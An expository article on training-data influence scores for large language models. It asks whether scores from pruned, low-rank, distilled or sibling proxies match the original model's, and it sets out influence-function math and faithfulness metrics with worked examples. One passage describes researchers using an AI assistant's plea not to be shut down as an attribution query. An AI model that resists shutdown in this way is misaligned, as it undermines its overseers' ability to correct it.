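# Do influence scores from compressed models match those of the original model?

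## Influence scores, compressed models and why one is computed on the other

An influence score estimates how much a single training example affected what a machine-learning model does. Researchers use these scores to trace a harmful or surprising answer back to the documents behind it, to find mislabelled data, and to pick examples for fine-tuning. Computing the scores for a language model with billions of parameters takes a lot of computation because it requires a gradient for every example studied. Each gradient contains one number per parameter, showing how fast the model's loss (its measure of error) changes with that parameter. Researchers therefore often compute the scores on a model that needs less computation and assume that the results hold for the original.

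The *target model* is the original, uncompressed model, which researchers also call the dense model when contrasting it with a pruned one. A *proxy* is any model that needs less compute and is used in place of the target model. The *source example* is the training example whose influence is being scored, and the *query* is the test input or behaviour on which that influence is measured.

### From a counterfactual question to a formula

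Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the method from robust statistics into deep learning. They ask how a model's predictions would change if a given training example had been absent. Deleting the example and retraining would answer this, but it requires one training run per example. The influence function avoids retraining by estimating the change with a derivative.

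Let $\theta$ be the parameters that minimise the average loss over $n$ training examples, and let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss on an example $z$. Give one source example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ in that average and let the minimum shift. The parameters then move at the rate $-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta)$, where $\nabla L$ is the gradient with respect to $\theta$ and $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The chain rule turns this movement into a change in the loss on a query $q$:

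$$\frac{dL(q)}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla L(q,\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta)$$

Leaving the example out amounts to a weight change of $-1/n$. The predicted rise in the query's loss after removal is therefore $1/n$ times the same product without its minus sign. Later papers often drop both the sign and the constant and write the score as

$$I(z,q) = \nabla L(q,\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta)$$

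so that a positive score marks an example that lowers the query's loss. The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training set. Where the average loss curves steeply, the other examples hold the parameters in place and a single example has little effect; where it is nearly flat, the same gradient moves the parameters much further. A score with this factor is a *curvature-weighted score*.

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, reach a simpler score by a different route. Their method, TracIn, estimates how far the query's loss fell during the training steps that used the source example. One step of gradient descent on $z$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the parameters by $-\eta\nabla L(z,\theta)$, and to first order the query's loss falls by $\eta\,\nabla L(q,\theta)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta)$. Replaying every step of a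 long training run is impractical, so the practical version sums this quantity over saved checkpoints $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T$, with $\eta_t$ the learning rate around checkpoint $t$:

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t\, \nabla L(z,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(q,\theta_t)$$

With a single checkpoint, the learning rate is a constant that doesn't change the ranking of examples, so the *TracIn score* reduces to the inner product $\nabla L(z,\theta)\cdot\nabla L(q,\theta)$. This is the influence function with the identity matrix in place of the Hessian. It can also estimate what a training step on an example would do when the model has never trained on that example, so it can be used to choose fine-tuning data.

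The first-order step is a good approximation on small networks. On a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual change in loss at each training step. Relying on only a few checkpoints reduces accuracy more. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists it as a possible source of error. In the digit experiment, one checkpoint from the middle of training gave scores closer to those computed step by step than the last checkpoint did, because gradients shrink once the loss flattens.

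The curvature-weighted formula depends on stronger assumptions, namely that the loss is strictly convex and that training reached its minimum. Koh and Liang found a close match with actual retraining for logistic regression, which meets these assumptions, but large neural networks do not meet them. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) computed scores for models of up to 52 billion parameters. They treat the scores as an approximation to a more local quantity, how the parameters respond near their trained values, and leave open how well that quantity captures what happens in training. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They blamed errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertain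 convergence in fine-tuning and, more fundamentally, the fact that a change in parameters need not go with a change in behaviour. A proxy that reproduced the target's scores perfectly would also reproduce these faults.

### One linear layer, with numbers

Most of a language model's parameters sit in linear layers. Such a layer takes an input vector $h$ and multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$ to give an output $y = Wh$. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, supplies the vector $\delta$, the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. The weight in row $i$ and column $j$ multiplies $h_j$ and contributes to $y_i$, so the loss changes with it at the rate $\delta_i h_j$. The gradient for the whole matrix is the outer product of the two vectors:

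$$\nabla_W L = \delta\, h^{\top}$$

Write $h'$ and $\delta'$ for the query's vectors. The layer's contribution to the TracIn score is then a product of two similarities, one between backpropagated gradients and one between inputs:

$$\langle \delta h^{\top},\, \delta' h'^{\top}\rangle = (\delta\cdot\delta')\,(h\cdot h')$$

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs. Let the source example have $h=(1,2)$ and $\delta=(3,-1)$, and let the query have $h'=(2,1)$ and $\delta'=(1,1)$. The two gradients are

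$$\delta h^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}3&6\\-1&-2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \delta' h'^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying them entry by entry and adding gives $6+6-2-2=8$. The short way also gives 8, since $\delta\cdot\delta'=2$ and $h\cdot h'=4$. At a learning rate of 0.01, one training step on the source example should lower the query's loss by about 0.08. If the query instead had $\delta'=(-1,1)$, the two examples' inputs would be just as similar, but the score would be $-4\times 4=-16$ and the step would raise the query's loss.

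A language model processes a sequence as many tokens (words or pieces of words), and the layer's gradient for the sequence is the sum of one outer product per token. The layer's score for a pair of sequences is therefore a sum of products of this kind, one for each pair of tokens across the two sequences. The score for the whole model is the sum of the layers' scores.

The matrix $W$ does not appear in the product, so compression affects the score indirectly. Altered weights in earlier layers change the input $h$, and altered weights anywhere in the network can change $\delta$. A small change in a gradient can change the score a lot. Suppose that compression changes the query's $\delta'$ from $(1,1)$ to $(0.5,1)$ and changes nothing else. The old and new query gradients still have a cosine similarity of about 0.95, but $\delta\cdot\delta'$ falls from 2 to 0.5 and the score from 8 to 2. The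 score falls this much because the source and query gradients were already far from parallel, which made the score a small difference between larger terms.

### K-FAC and random projection

A model with $p$ parameters has a Hessian with $p^2$ entries, and Koh and Liang put the cost of forming and inverting it at the order of $np^2+p^3$ operations. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) makes the problem manageable by ignoring interactions between layers and approximating the curvature of each layer by the product of two small matrices, $C_h$, the average of $hh^{\top}$, and $C_\delta$, the average of $\delta\delta^{\top}$. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the exact block has about $2.8\times10^{14}$ entries and the two factors together about 34 million. The layer's score for a pair of single tokens keeps its product form:

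$$(\delta^{\top} C_\delta^{-1}\delta')\,(h^{\top} C_h^{-1} h')$$

If the two inputs in the example above are uncorrelated, with average squares of 4 and 1, and $C_\delta$ is the identity, then the input factor falls from 4 to $\tfrac{2}{4}+2=2.5$ and the score falls from 8 to 5. The match on the first input counts for less because that input is large on most examples. Grosse and colleagues used a refinement of K-FAC called EK-FAC, which keeps K-FAC's directions and re-estimates the curvature along each. Researchers also add a small constant to the curvature matrix, a step called damping, because a neural network's Hessian may have no inverse.

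Random projection shortens the gradients instead. Garima and colleagues multiply each gradient by a random matrix with $k$ rows, where $k$ is far smaller than $p$, and store the $k$ resulting numbers. If the random entries are suitably scaled, the inner product of two shortened gradients equals the original inner product on average, and a larger $k$ reduces the noise. TRAK, an attribution method from 2023, uses this kind of projection, and *Two for the Price of One* (Makni, Ponomareva and Mazumder, 2026) uses it to reduce each gradient to 8,192 numbers before comparing pruned and dense models. Multiplying by a dense random matrix takes on the order of $kp$ operations, while computing the gradient takes on the order of $p$. LoGRA, a later method, avoids this by using the outer-product form. It multiplies $h$ and $\delta$ separately by small random matrices with $r$ rows each and never assembles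 the full gradient. At its usual setting of $r=64$, a layer's gradient shrinks to $64\times64=4{,}096$ numbers.

### Ways of making a proxy

A *compressed proxy* is made from the target model's own weights. Pruning sets some of them to zero. Unstructured pruning can remove any weights in a matrix, as long as the total meets a budget. The 2:4 pattern leaves at most two non-zero weights in every block of four, and recent Nvidia chips can exploit this pattern. For example, $(0.9, -0.1, 0.4, 0.05)$ might become $(0.9, 0, 0.4, 0)$. Pruning can simply drop the smallest weights, but better methods run a few calibration texts through the model and choose which weights to remove so that each layer's output stays close to the original. They often adjust the remaining weights for the same purpose. The *compression level* is the share of parameters removed from the compressed layers.

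Low-rank factorisation replaces $W$ with a product $AB$ of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one. If $W$ is $m\times n$ and the rank is $r$, the number of parameters falls from $mn$ to $r(m+n)$. For the 4,096-by-4,096 layer, a compression level of 50% means a rank of 1,024, only a quarter of the full rank. Sparse-plus-low-rank compression approximates $W$ by the sum of a pruned matrix and a low-rank correction. Quantisation keeps every weight but rounds it to a coarse grid so that it can be stored in fewer bits. Because this removes no parameters, the compression is naturally measured in bits per weight.

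A pruned matrix has the same shape as the original, and its gradient can be computed even for the zeroed weights, so one can compare the proxy's gradient with the target's entry by entry. The trainable parameters of a low-rank proxy are $A$ and $B$, whose gradients have different dimensions from the target's, so one must first map both models' gradients into a common space to compare them.

A *distilled proxy* is a smaller model that learns to imitate the target's outputs, usually by minimising a measure of the difference between the two models' output probabilities. Its training objective does not cover the internal vectors $h$ and $\delta$ from which scores are computed. A proxy can belong to more than one category. In *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) factorise the target's weights and then train the factors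 to match the target's gradients as well as its outputs.

A *sibling proxy* is a smaller model that the developer trained separately and released in the same family, such as Llama-3.2-1B for Llama-3.2-3B. Siblings are popular because they need no construction, but their weights do not correspond to the target's, so only scores and rankings can be compared directly. Chen and colleagues add that siblings come in only a few fixed sizes, that little is known about how their learning on a given dataset relates to the target's, and that there has been no systematic way to make them more like the target. Size alone can change which sequences receive the highest scores. Grosse and colleagues used an AI assistant's plea not to be shut down as a query. For a model with 810 million parameters, the twenty most influential sequences shared short strings of words with the query but had little connection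 to its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they shared few words with the query but many of its themes, and one described a character struggling to survive in a desert.

### Compressing gradients instead of the model

Much of the literature on "compression" for influence functions is about storing the target model's gradients in less space, not about compressing the model. Heo, Rosser and Kim note in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (September 2026) that one example's gradient for a model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 gigabytes in half precision, so 10,000 examples would fill 160 terabytes. Their method projects each gradient onto a limited number of directions, chosen using EK-FAC statistics and the training gradients, and then keeps only the sign of each coordinate and one scale factor per layer. For a model with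 32 billion parameters, this cuts storage from 62.4 gigabytes per example to about 116 kilobytes.

Zhang and Amiri (2025), in *Toward Efficient Influence Function*, use a cruder method borrowed from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. They keep only a random subset of the gradient's entries, which avoids storing a projection matrix and multiplying by it.

In both cases the full model still has to process each source example forwards and backwards before its gradient can be compressed. Heo and colleagues measured 0.247 seconds per example for the 32-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia B200 chip, including gradient computation. At that rate 270,000 examples, a plausible size for a fine-tuning collection, take about 18.5 hours. Later queries can reuse the stored results, but a proxy model is meant to reduce this initial computation. Gradient compression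 and proxy models can be combined, and Makni and colleagues apply both TRAK's and LoGRA's projections to gradients from compressed models. Errors can then come from either the projection or the model, so high fidelity for compressed gradients is not evidence about compressed models.

### What a proxy saves, and what "match" can mean

Chen and colleagues timed the influence calculation on a single Nvidia GH200. It took about 90 minutes with Llama-3.2-3B and about 40 minutes with Llama-3.2-1B, which has a third of the parameters. Low-rank proxies built from the 3B model took 38 to 44 minutes, plus less than ten minutes to build each one. Most laboratories can spare an hour and a half, but the case for proxies is stronger when the target has 70 billion parameters or the source set is much larger than a fine-tuning collection.

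Pruned proxies are harder to justify as a way to save computing time. Zeroed weights save time only where the hardware skips them, and Makni and colleagues cite a 1.32-fold inference speed-up for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 2:4 sparsity and a low-rank correction. Pruning also takes time. Their method needed about 42 minutes on one Nvidia L40 to remove half the weights of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B. A pruned proxy is easier to justify if the pruned model already exists for another purpose, such as cheaper serving.

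The claim that a proxy's scores match the target's can mean one of three things. The first is *score agreement*, meaning that the proxy's gradients, scores or rankings are close to the target's on the same source examples and queries. Testing this takes two sets of gradients and no retraining. The second is that the proxy's scores predict what happens when the target is retrained on different data. The usual test is the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), the rank correlation between the outcomes that the scores predict and those observed after retraining on random subsets. The third is *selection utility*, meaning that the target performs well after training on the examples that the proxy's scores selected. Showing one of these does not establish the others. For example, a proxy can agree closely with a target whose own scores predict retraining badly, and two proxies can choose largely different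 examples that train the target equally well.

The discussion so far assumes that the dense model is the one to be explained. If a developer deploys the pruned or quantised version, someone investigating its behaviour needs the influences on that version, and disagreement with the dense model's scores is no longer an error. However, the counterfactual becomes less direct, because leaving out a training example would change the dense model first and the deployed model only after a new round of compression. A gradient taken at the compressed weights does not account for that step.

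## Ways to measure whether a proxy's scores are faithful

The easiest things to compare between a proxy and its target are their outputs, but matching outputs do not guarantee matching influence scores. Take a model with four parameters that turns an input $(x_1,x_2)$ into $a_1b_1x_1+a_2b_2x_2$. With all four parameters at 1 the output is $x_1+x_2$, and it stays the same if $a_1$ rises to 3 and $b_1$ falls to 1/3. The gradients do change. If the loss responds to the output at the same rate on every example, the inner product of the gradients for inputs $x$ and $x'$ is proportional to

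$$(a_1^2+b_1^2)\,x_1x_1' + (a_2^2+b_2^2)\,x_2x_2'$$

For the query $(1,1)$, the original parameters give the source examples $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$ scores of 2 and 4. The altered parameters give them 9.1 and 4, so the ranking reverses even though both models compute the same function. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) similarly warns that distilled proxies may have very different gradients from the original model on the same data, even when their decision boundaries are very similar. A test of faithfulness therefore has to compare gradients or scores, or retrain the target.

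### Cosine similarity of gradients

Let $g_i$ be the target's gradient on example $i$ and $\hat g_i$ the proxy's, both in the same coordinates. The mean cosine similarity over $n$ examples is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{g_i\cdot\hat g_i}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert\hat g_i\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means that every pair of gradients points the same way. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have a cosine near 0, with a typical size of $1/\sqrt d$, or about 0.011 for gradients projected to 8,192 dimensions. But the gradients of unrelated texts may have much in common, so a stricter baseline than zero is the cosine between the target's gradient on one example and the proxy's gradient on a different one.

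Makni and colleagues report the measure separately for source examples and queries, and in two versions. The plain version corresponds to TracIn scores. For the curvature-weighted version, they multiply each layer's gradient by $C_\delta^{-1/2}$ on one side and $C_h^{-1/2}$ on the other, so that the inner product of two weighted gradients is the K-FAC score. They take both curvature factors from the dense model, even when weighting the compressed model's gradients. This isolates the error in the gradients but leaves out the additional error from estimating the curvature on the compressed model.

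Cosine similarity does not depend on a gradient's length. If the proxy doubles the gradient of one source example and reproduces all the others, every cosine is still 1, but that example's scores double and it may rank higher. Cosine similarity also does not account for the direction of an error, although the error's effect on a score depends on its direction relative to the other gradient in the product. In the linear-layer example of the previous section, using a query gradient with a cosine of 0.95 to the original reduced the score from 8 to 2.

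### Agreement between rankings

Someone who traces an answer back to its sources usually reads a ranked list. Let $s_i(q)$ be the target's score for source example $i$ on query $q$, and $\hat s_i(q)$ the proxy's. If $d_i$ is the difference between the example's two ranks and there are no ties, the Spearman correlation for that query is

$$\rho(q)=1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Researchers average the rank correlation over queries. It runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one, and unrelated rankings give 0 on average. With 1,000 source examples, the number in Makni and colleagues' main comparison, the correlation between unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.03 for a single query. Averaging over 100 queries reduces this by less than a factor of 10 because every query ranks the same source examples.

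The Spearman correlation counts a swap between ranks 500 and 510 as heavily as one between ranks 1 and 11. For most queries the great majority of source examples are irrelevant, and their order is of no interest. The overlap of the top 5% looks only at the part of the list that people use. If $T_k(q)$ is the set of the target's $k$ highest-scoring examples, with $k$ equal to 5% of $n$, and $\hat T_k(q)$ is the proxy's, then

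$$R(q)=\frac{|T_k(q)\cap\hat T_k(q)|}{k}$$

If a ranking is random, each of the target's top examples has a 5% chance of landing in its top 5%, so the expected overlap is 5%. With 1,000 source examples, that is 2.5 shared examples out of 50, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. When Makni and colleagues selected 5% of a fine-tuning collection at random, the selection shared 4.45% of its examples with one target model's selection and 4.94% with another's.

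The overlap depends on an arbitrary cut-off, and an example that the proxy ranks just below that cut-off counts as a complete miss. The overlap also leaves out the bottom of the list, which contains the examples that raise the query's loss. An investigator who wants to know which documents discouraged a behaviour would also need the overlap of the lowest 5%.

### When a shared direction hides the loss of influence

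A proxy's scores can have a perfect ranking correlation with the original model's and still lose important information. Suppose a model has two parameters, and three source examples have the gradients A $(5,1)$, B $(4,-1)$ and C $(3,1)$. Two queries have the gradients $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$. Compression removes the second coordinate from every gradient, so both queries have the same gradient in the proxy. The table gives the plain TracIn scores and the scores after curvature weighting, with inverse-curvature weights of 1/100 and 1 for the two coordinates.

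| Source example | Target, query (10, 1) | Target, query (10, −1) | Proxy, either query | Weighted target, query (10, 1) | Weighted target, query (10, −1) | Weighted proxy, either query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (5, 1) | 51 | 49 | 50 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| B (4, −1) | 39 | 41 | 40 | −0.6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| C (3, 1) | 31 | 29 | 30 | 1.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 |

On the plain scores, both models rank the examples A, B, C for both queries, and the Spearman correlation is 1. With curvature weights, the target's order is A, C, B for the query $(10,1)$ and B, A, C for the query $(10,-1)$, while the proxy still gives A, B, C for both. Each target ranking differs from the proxy's by one swap of neighbours, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and the correlation falls to $1-12/24=0.5$ for both queries. More seriously, the proxy gives A and C positive scores for the query $(10,-1)$, although training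 on either would raise the loss.

The first coordinate is large in every gradient, so it dominates the plain scores and ranks the examples in the same order for every query. Only the second coordinate distinguishes the two queries, but losing it does not change the plain ranking. Plain cosine similarity also fails to detect the loss. The three source gradients have plain cosines between 0.95 and 0.98, but weighted cosines between 0.29 and 0.45. Real language models have far more than two directions, but if their gradients also share a strong common component, high plain agreement may be weak evidence that a proxy preserves query-specific influence.

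Two ways to check for this take little compute. One is to compare the proxy's ranking for one query with the target's ranking for a different query. In the example, this mismatched correlation is also 1 on the plain scores, so the matched correlation of 1 is no evidence that the proxy distinguishes queries. The other is to subtract each source example's average over all queries before comparing scores. The target's plain scores then become 1, −1 and 1 for the query $(10,1)$ and −1, 1 and −1 for the query $(10,-1)$, while the proxy's scores all become zero.

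### The linear datamodeling score

None of these measures shows whether the scores predict anything about training. To test that for a proxy, one draws $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training data, often half of it each, and retrains the target model on each subset. The outcome $F(S_j,q)$ is the retrained model's performance on the query, such as its negative loss. The proxy's prediction for a subset is the sum of its scores for the examples in it, so the formula for the LDS is

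$$\mathrm{LDS}(q)=\mathrm{Spearman}\Big(\{F(S_j,q)\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \Big\{\sum_{i\in S_j}\hat s_i(q)\Big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big)$$

It matters that the outcomes come from retraining the target, because a proxy's scores could predict the proxy's own retraining outcomes well and the target's badly. Zhang and colleagues measure outcomes on 50 retrained copies of each target. They also include the target's own architecture among the proxies, which shows how much less accurately the other proxies predict the target's outcomes.

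Useless scores have an expected LDS of 0, but with 50 subsets their LDS on a single query has a standard deviation of 0.14. Averaging over queries only partly reduces this noise, because the same retrained models are used for every query. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that using few subsets also makes the usual estimate too close to zero on average. By their formula, the shortfall for a weak correlation is roughly $1/(m+1)$, where $m$ is the number of subsets, or about 2% with 50 subsets and 20% with four. Averaging over more queries does not remove this bias, but a known correction does. In their test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, estimates from 32 subsets with the correction were as accurate as estimates from 96 without it.

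The main obstacle to measuring faithfulness by retraining is the compute it takes. According to *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025), such measures typically need hundreds or even thousands of retraining runs, which rules them out for the large models that make proxies attractive.

LDS also tests only predictions that are sums of individual scores. If a training set contains two copies of a document, removing one may not change the model's answer while removing both does, and no pair of fixed scores can represent that. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that different functions from subsets to outcomes can have the same individual scores, and LDS cannot distinguish them. Random halves of the data are also a weak test of the top of the ranking, because each subset leaves out about half of the most influential examples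 along with half of everything else. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a brittleness test, which counts how many of the top-ranked examples one must remove before the retrained model changes its answer.

### Equal LDS does not mean equal scores

Two sets of scores can predict retraining about equally well and have almost nothing in common. If two predictors correlate with the same outcome at $a$ and $b$, their correlation $r$ with each other must satisfy

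$$ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\ \le\ r\ \le\ ab+\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

If each variable is pictured as an arrow, the correlation between two variables is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. Correlations of 0.21 and 0.19 with the outcome correspond to angles of about 78° and 79°. Two arrows at these angles to the outcome can point in almost the same direction or be up to about 157° apart. With $a=0.21$ and $b=0.19$, the formula gives $0.04\pm0.96$, so $r$ can be anywhere between about −0.92 and about 1.

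*Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) reports an LDS of 0.21 for a large image classifier's own scores and at least 0.19 for those of much smaller proxies. These similar values don't establish whether the same training images score highly under both models. As separate evidence, the paper shows some examples in which the top images largely overlap.

The bound also holds for Spearman correlations, since they are Pearson correlations between ranks. Strictly, it applies to predictions for subsets, not to individual scores. But across random subsets of a fixed size, the Pearson correlation between two sets of predictions made by summing scores equals the Pearson correlation between the two lists of scores, so the scores can differ just as widely. Similar LDS values guarantee a positive correlation between two sets of predictions only when both values exceed about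 0.71. When both are 0.9, the correlation must be at least 0.62.

### Selection utility

A developer who wants influence scores only for choosing training data can test that use directly. One adds up each source example's scores over a set of queries, trains the target on the highest-scoring examples and measures its performance $U$ on held-out questions. The chance level here is the performance after training on a random selection of the same size, and the natural reference is the performance after training on the target's own selection. The share of the possible gain that a proxy retains is

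$$\frac{U_{\text{proxy}}-U_{\text{random}}}{U_{\text{target}}-U_{\text{random}}}$$

This ratio is meaningful only if its denominator is large compared with the noise. In Makni and colleagues' experiment with Llama-2-7B, random data gave 39.81% accuracy and the target's own selection gave 42.59%, a gap of 30 questions out of 1,080. With Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 48.89% and 49.54%, a gap of seven questions. A test with a gap that small can hardly separate a good proxy from a bad one.

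A proxy can do well on this test without crediting the right examples, because a large collection usually contains many examples that teach the same thing. Errors on individual queries can also cancel when scores are added over queries. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* describes data selection and wrong-label detection as giving only a partial picture of score quality, because each is tied to one application.

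### What the target's own scores estimate

Cosine similarity and ranking agreement use the target model's scores as the standard. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) tested how well influence scores match the effect of leaving out a training example. They trained small networks on handwritten digits, removed one random example at a time and retrained from the same initial parameters. Across five architectures, the Spearman correlation between the influence estimates and the actual change in test loss ranged from −0.08 to 0.12. With twenty removals per network, these values are indistinguishable from zero.

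The same estimates correlated at 0.52 to 0.99 with a different quantity, the *proximal Bregman response function*. This function describes a small adjustment to the finished model instead of a new training run. Starting from the trained parameters $\theta_s$, one looks for parameters that make the model worse on the removed example $z$ while keeping its predictions on the training data, and the parameters themselves, close to what they were:

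$$\arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}D\big(f(\theta,x_i),f(\theta_s,x_i)\big)-\epsilon L(z,\theta)+\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_s\rVert^2$$

Here $f(\theta,x_i)$ is the model's prediction on training input $x_i$, and $D$ is a Bregman divergence that measures how far the new prediction has moved from the old one. For the usual losses, the first term is equivalent to training on the model's own predictions instead of the true labels. The middle term raises the loss on $z$, with strength $\epsilon$. The last term, with strength $\gamma$, is the damping that influence calculations add to the Hessian. The function describes what would happen if the model unlearned one example and otherwise changed as little as possible.

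Leave-one-out retraining differs from what influence functions estimate in three ways. It starts from the initial parameters, it can end far from the trained ones, and it may continue to fit the other examples if the original training stopped early. Bae and colleagues found that these differences account for most of the mismatch between influence scores and retraining results. The errors from the first-order approximation and from inverting the Hessian were much smaller. Their networks were tiny by present standards, and the largest language model had two layers. If the finding holds for larger models, a proxy whose scores match its target's estimates the effect of making the trained target unlearn an example, which is useful for finding wrong labels, rather than the effect of never training on that example.

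A newer account links the scores more closely to retraining. Training twice on the same data produces different models because the initial parameters and the order of the examples are random. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) therefore treats training as drawing a model from a distribution and studies how removing an example changes that distribution. The paper proves that the result of differentiating through a long run of stochastic gradient descent converges to the influence function plus a component in directions where the loss is flat. The proof does not need a convex loss, but it assumes a suitably decaying learning rate and convergence to a local minimum, among other technical conditions. Shifting each trained model by its influence estimate then gives approximate samples from the distribution of models trained without the example.

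On this view, a single retrained model is a poor test of either the target or the proxy, since it differs from the original partly because of the change in data and partly because of randomness in training. The mean outcome is also an incomplete test. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that removing an example can widen or narrow the spread of outcomes without changing their average, and LDS would give such an example no weight.

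### LDS and the individual checkpoint

An investigator usually wants to explain an answer from one particular model, but Zhang and colleagues note that LDS cannot be used to evaluate attribution for a single model. LDS compares the scores with what a given architecture and training procedure tend to produce on different subsets of the training data. It can therefore show whether a proxy's scores suit the target's setup, but not whether they reproduce the attribution for one trained checkpoint. TracIn is awkward to evaluate with LDS because it follows a single training run.

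In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) avoid the averaging by fixing every source of randomness, so the outcome depends only on the data, and then differentiating exactly through the whole training run. When they dropped random 1% subsets of the data, their predictions reached an LDS of 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model, on instruction-tuning data. The best of the usual methods reached about 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than chance on Gemma-2B. This shows that the effect of data on one specific model can be predictable, and that the standard scores may miss most of it.

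Mlodozeniec and colleagues object to fixed seeds because training is chaotic. Deleting even one example can shift every later batch and send the run to a different solution. Ilyas and Engstrom avoid this by giving removed examples zero weight, which leaves the batches unchanged, and by restricting the method to training procedures that respond smoothly to this reweighting. Their method takes three to five times as much compute per query as training the model, and it becomes less accurate as the share of dropped data grows. It could provide a reference for a few queries on a target that one can retrain exactly. Bae and colleagues' response function is another checkpoint-specific reference. It does not require the original training run, but it does require a new optimisation for every source example, each of which used half as many passes through the data as the original training.

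### The noise ceiling

The target's scores also depend on incidental choices, such as the random projection, the texts used to estimate the curvature and the training seed. The *noise ceiling* is the agreement between two sets of the target's scores that differ only in these choices. A proxy's agreement with the target is hard to interpret without this ceiling. An agreement of 0.75 would be close to perfect if the target agreed with itself at 0.78, but a substantial loss if it agreed with itself at 0.99.

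For small networks the ceiling can be low. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) compared scores from models that differed only in their initial parameters, the order of their data or their batch size, and found the scores very sensitive to each. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that noise often dominates the influence of single examples, and that more of this noise comes from the initial parameters than from the composition of the batches. It also found that larger models gave less reliable scores. In an extreme case reported by *f-INE* (2025), swapping the positions of two training images greatly changed the score of one of them. The bound above allows LDS to be stable even when the scores are not. *dattri* (2024) trained small image classifiers with five seeds and found little variation in LDS, except for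 methods whose LDS was close to zero.

If the noise in the two models is independent, a classical formula for measurement error links the observed correlation to the underlying one:

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{underlying}}\sqrt{R_{\text{target}}\,R_{\text{proxy}}}$$

Each $R$ is the correlation between two independent sets of scores from the same kind of model. If both equal 0.8, the observed correlation would be only 0.8 even if the underlying scores were identical, and an observed correlation of 0.72 would mean an underlying correlation of 0.9.

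It is reasonable to treat a sibling proxy as independent of the target, because it has its own initial parameters and data order. A compressed proxy inherits chance effects of the target's training, so it may agree with the target better than a second training run would. The right ceiling therefore depends on how the scores will be used. If they are meant to explain one checkpoint, only the projection and the curvature sample should vary between repeats. If they are meant to predict the results of retraining, the training seeds must vary too. Few people can repeat the pretraining of a large language model, but repeating a fine-tuning run is often feasible.

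Random projection can inflate the measured agreement between a proxy and its target. The gradients of two different examples are often nearly perpendicular, and the projection's error can then be larger than the score itself. If the target and the proxy have similar gradients and use the same random projection, as in Makni and colleagues' tests, their errors are also similar and count as agreement. Repeating the comparison with a separate projection for each model would show how much of the agreement comes from these shared errors.

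LDS has a further source of noise in the retrained models. Let $\lambda$ be the variance of the outcome between seeds on the same subset, divided by the variance of the average outcome between subsets. Vary and colleagues show that with $R$ retraining runs per subset, the expected Pearson correlation shrinks from its noise-free value $\rho$ to

$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

The median $\lambda$ across queries was 3.43 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, 0.39 for the small GPT-2 language model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, and 0.19 for the language model BERT fine-tuned on question answering. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, even perfect predictions would reach an LDS of only 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. For GPT-2, the limits are 0.85 and 0.96. A low LDS on images can therefore come largely from retraining noise, while the same LDS on fine-tuned language models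 suggests that the scores themselves are inaccurate. With two or more runs per subset, one can estimate $\lambda$ and correct for it. On CIFAR-10, this correction with two runs left less bias than averaging twenty runs without it.

Dividing the proxy's LDS by the target's also removes most of this effect, because the same noisy outcomes reduce both. The comparison is fair only if both sets of scores come from the same number of independently trained models. Averaging over several models reduces the noise in the scores and raises LDS, so an average over ten proxies could have a higher LDS than a single target model even if none of the proxies is faithful to it.

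## What theory says about preserving gradients when weights are compressed

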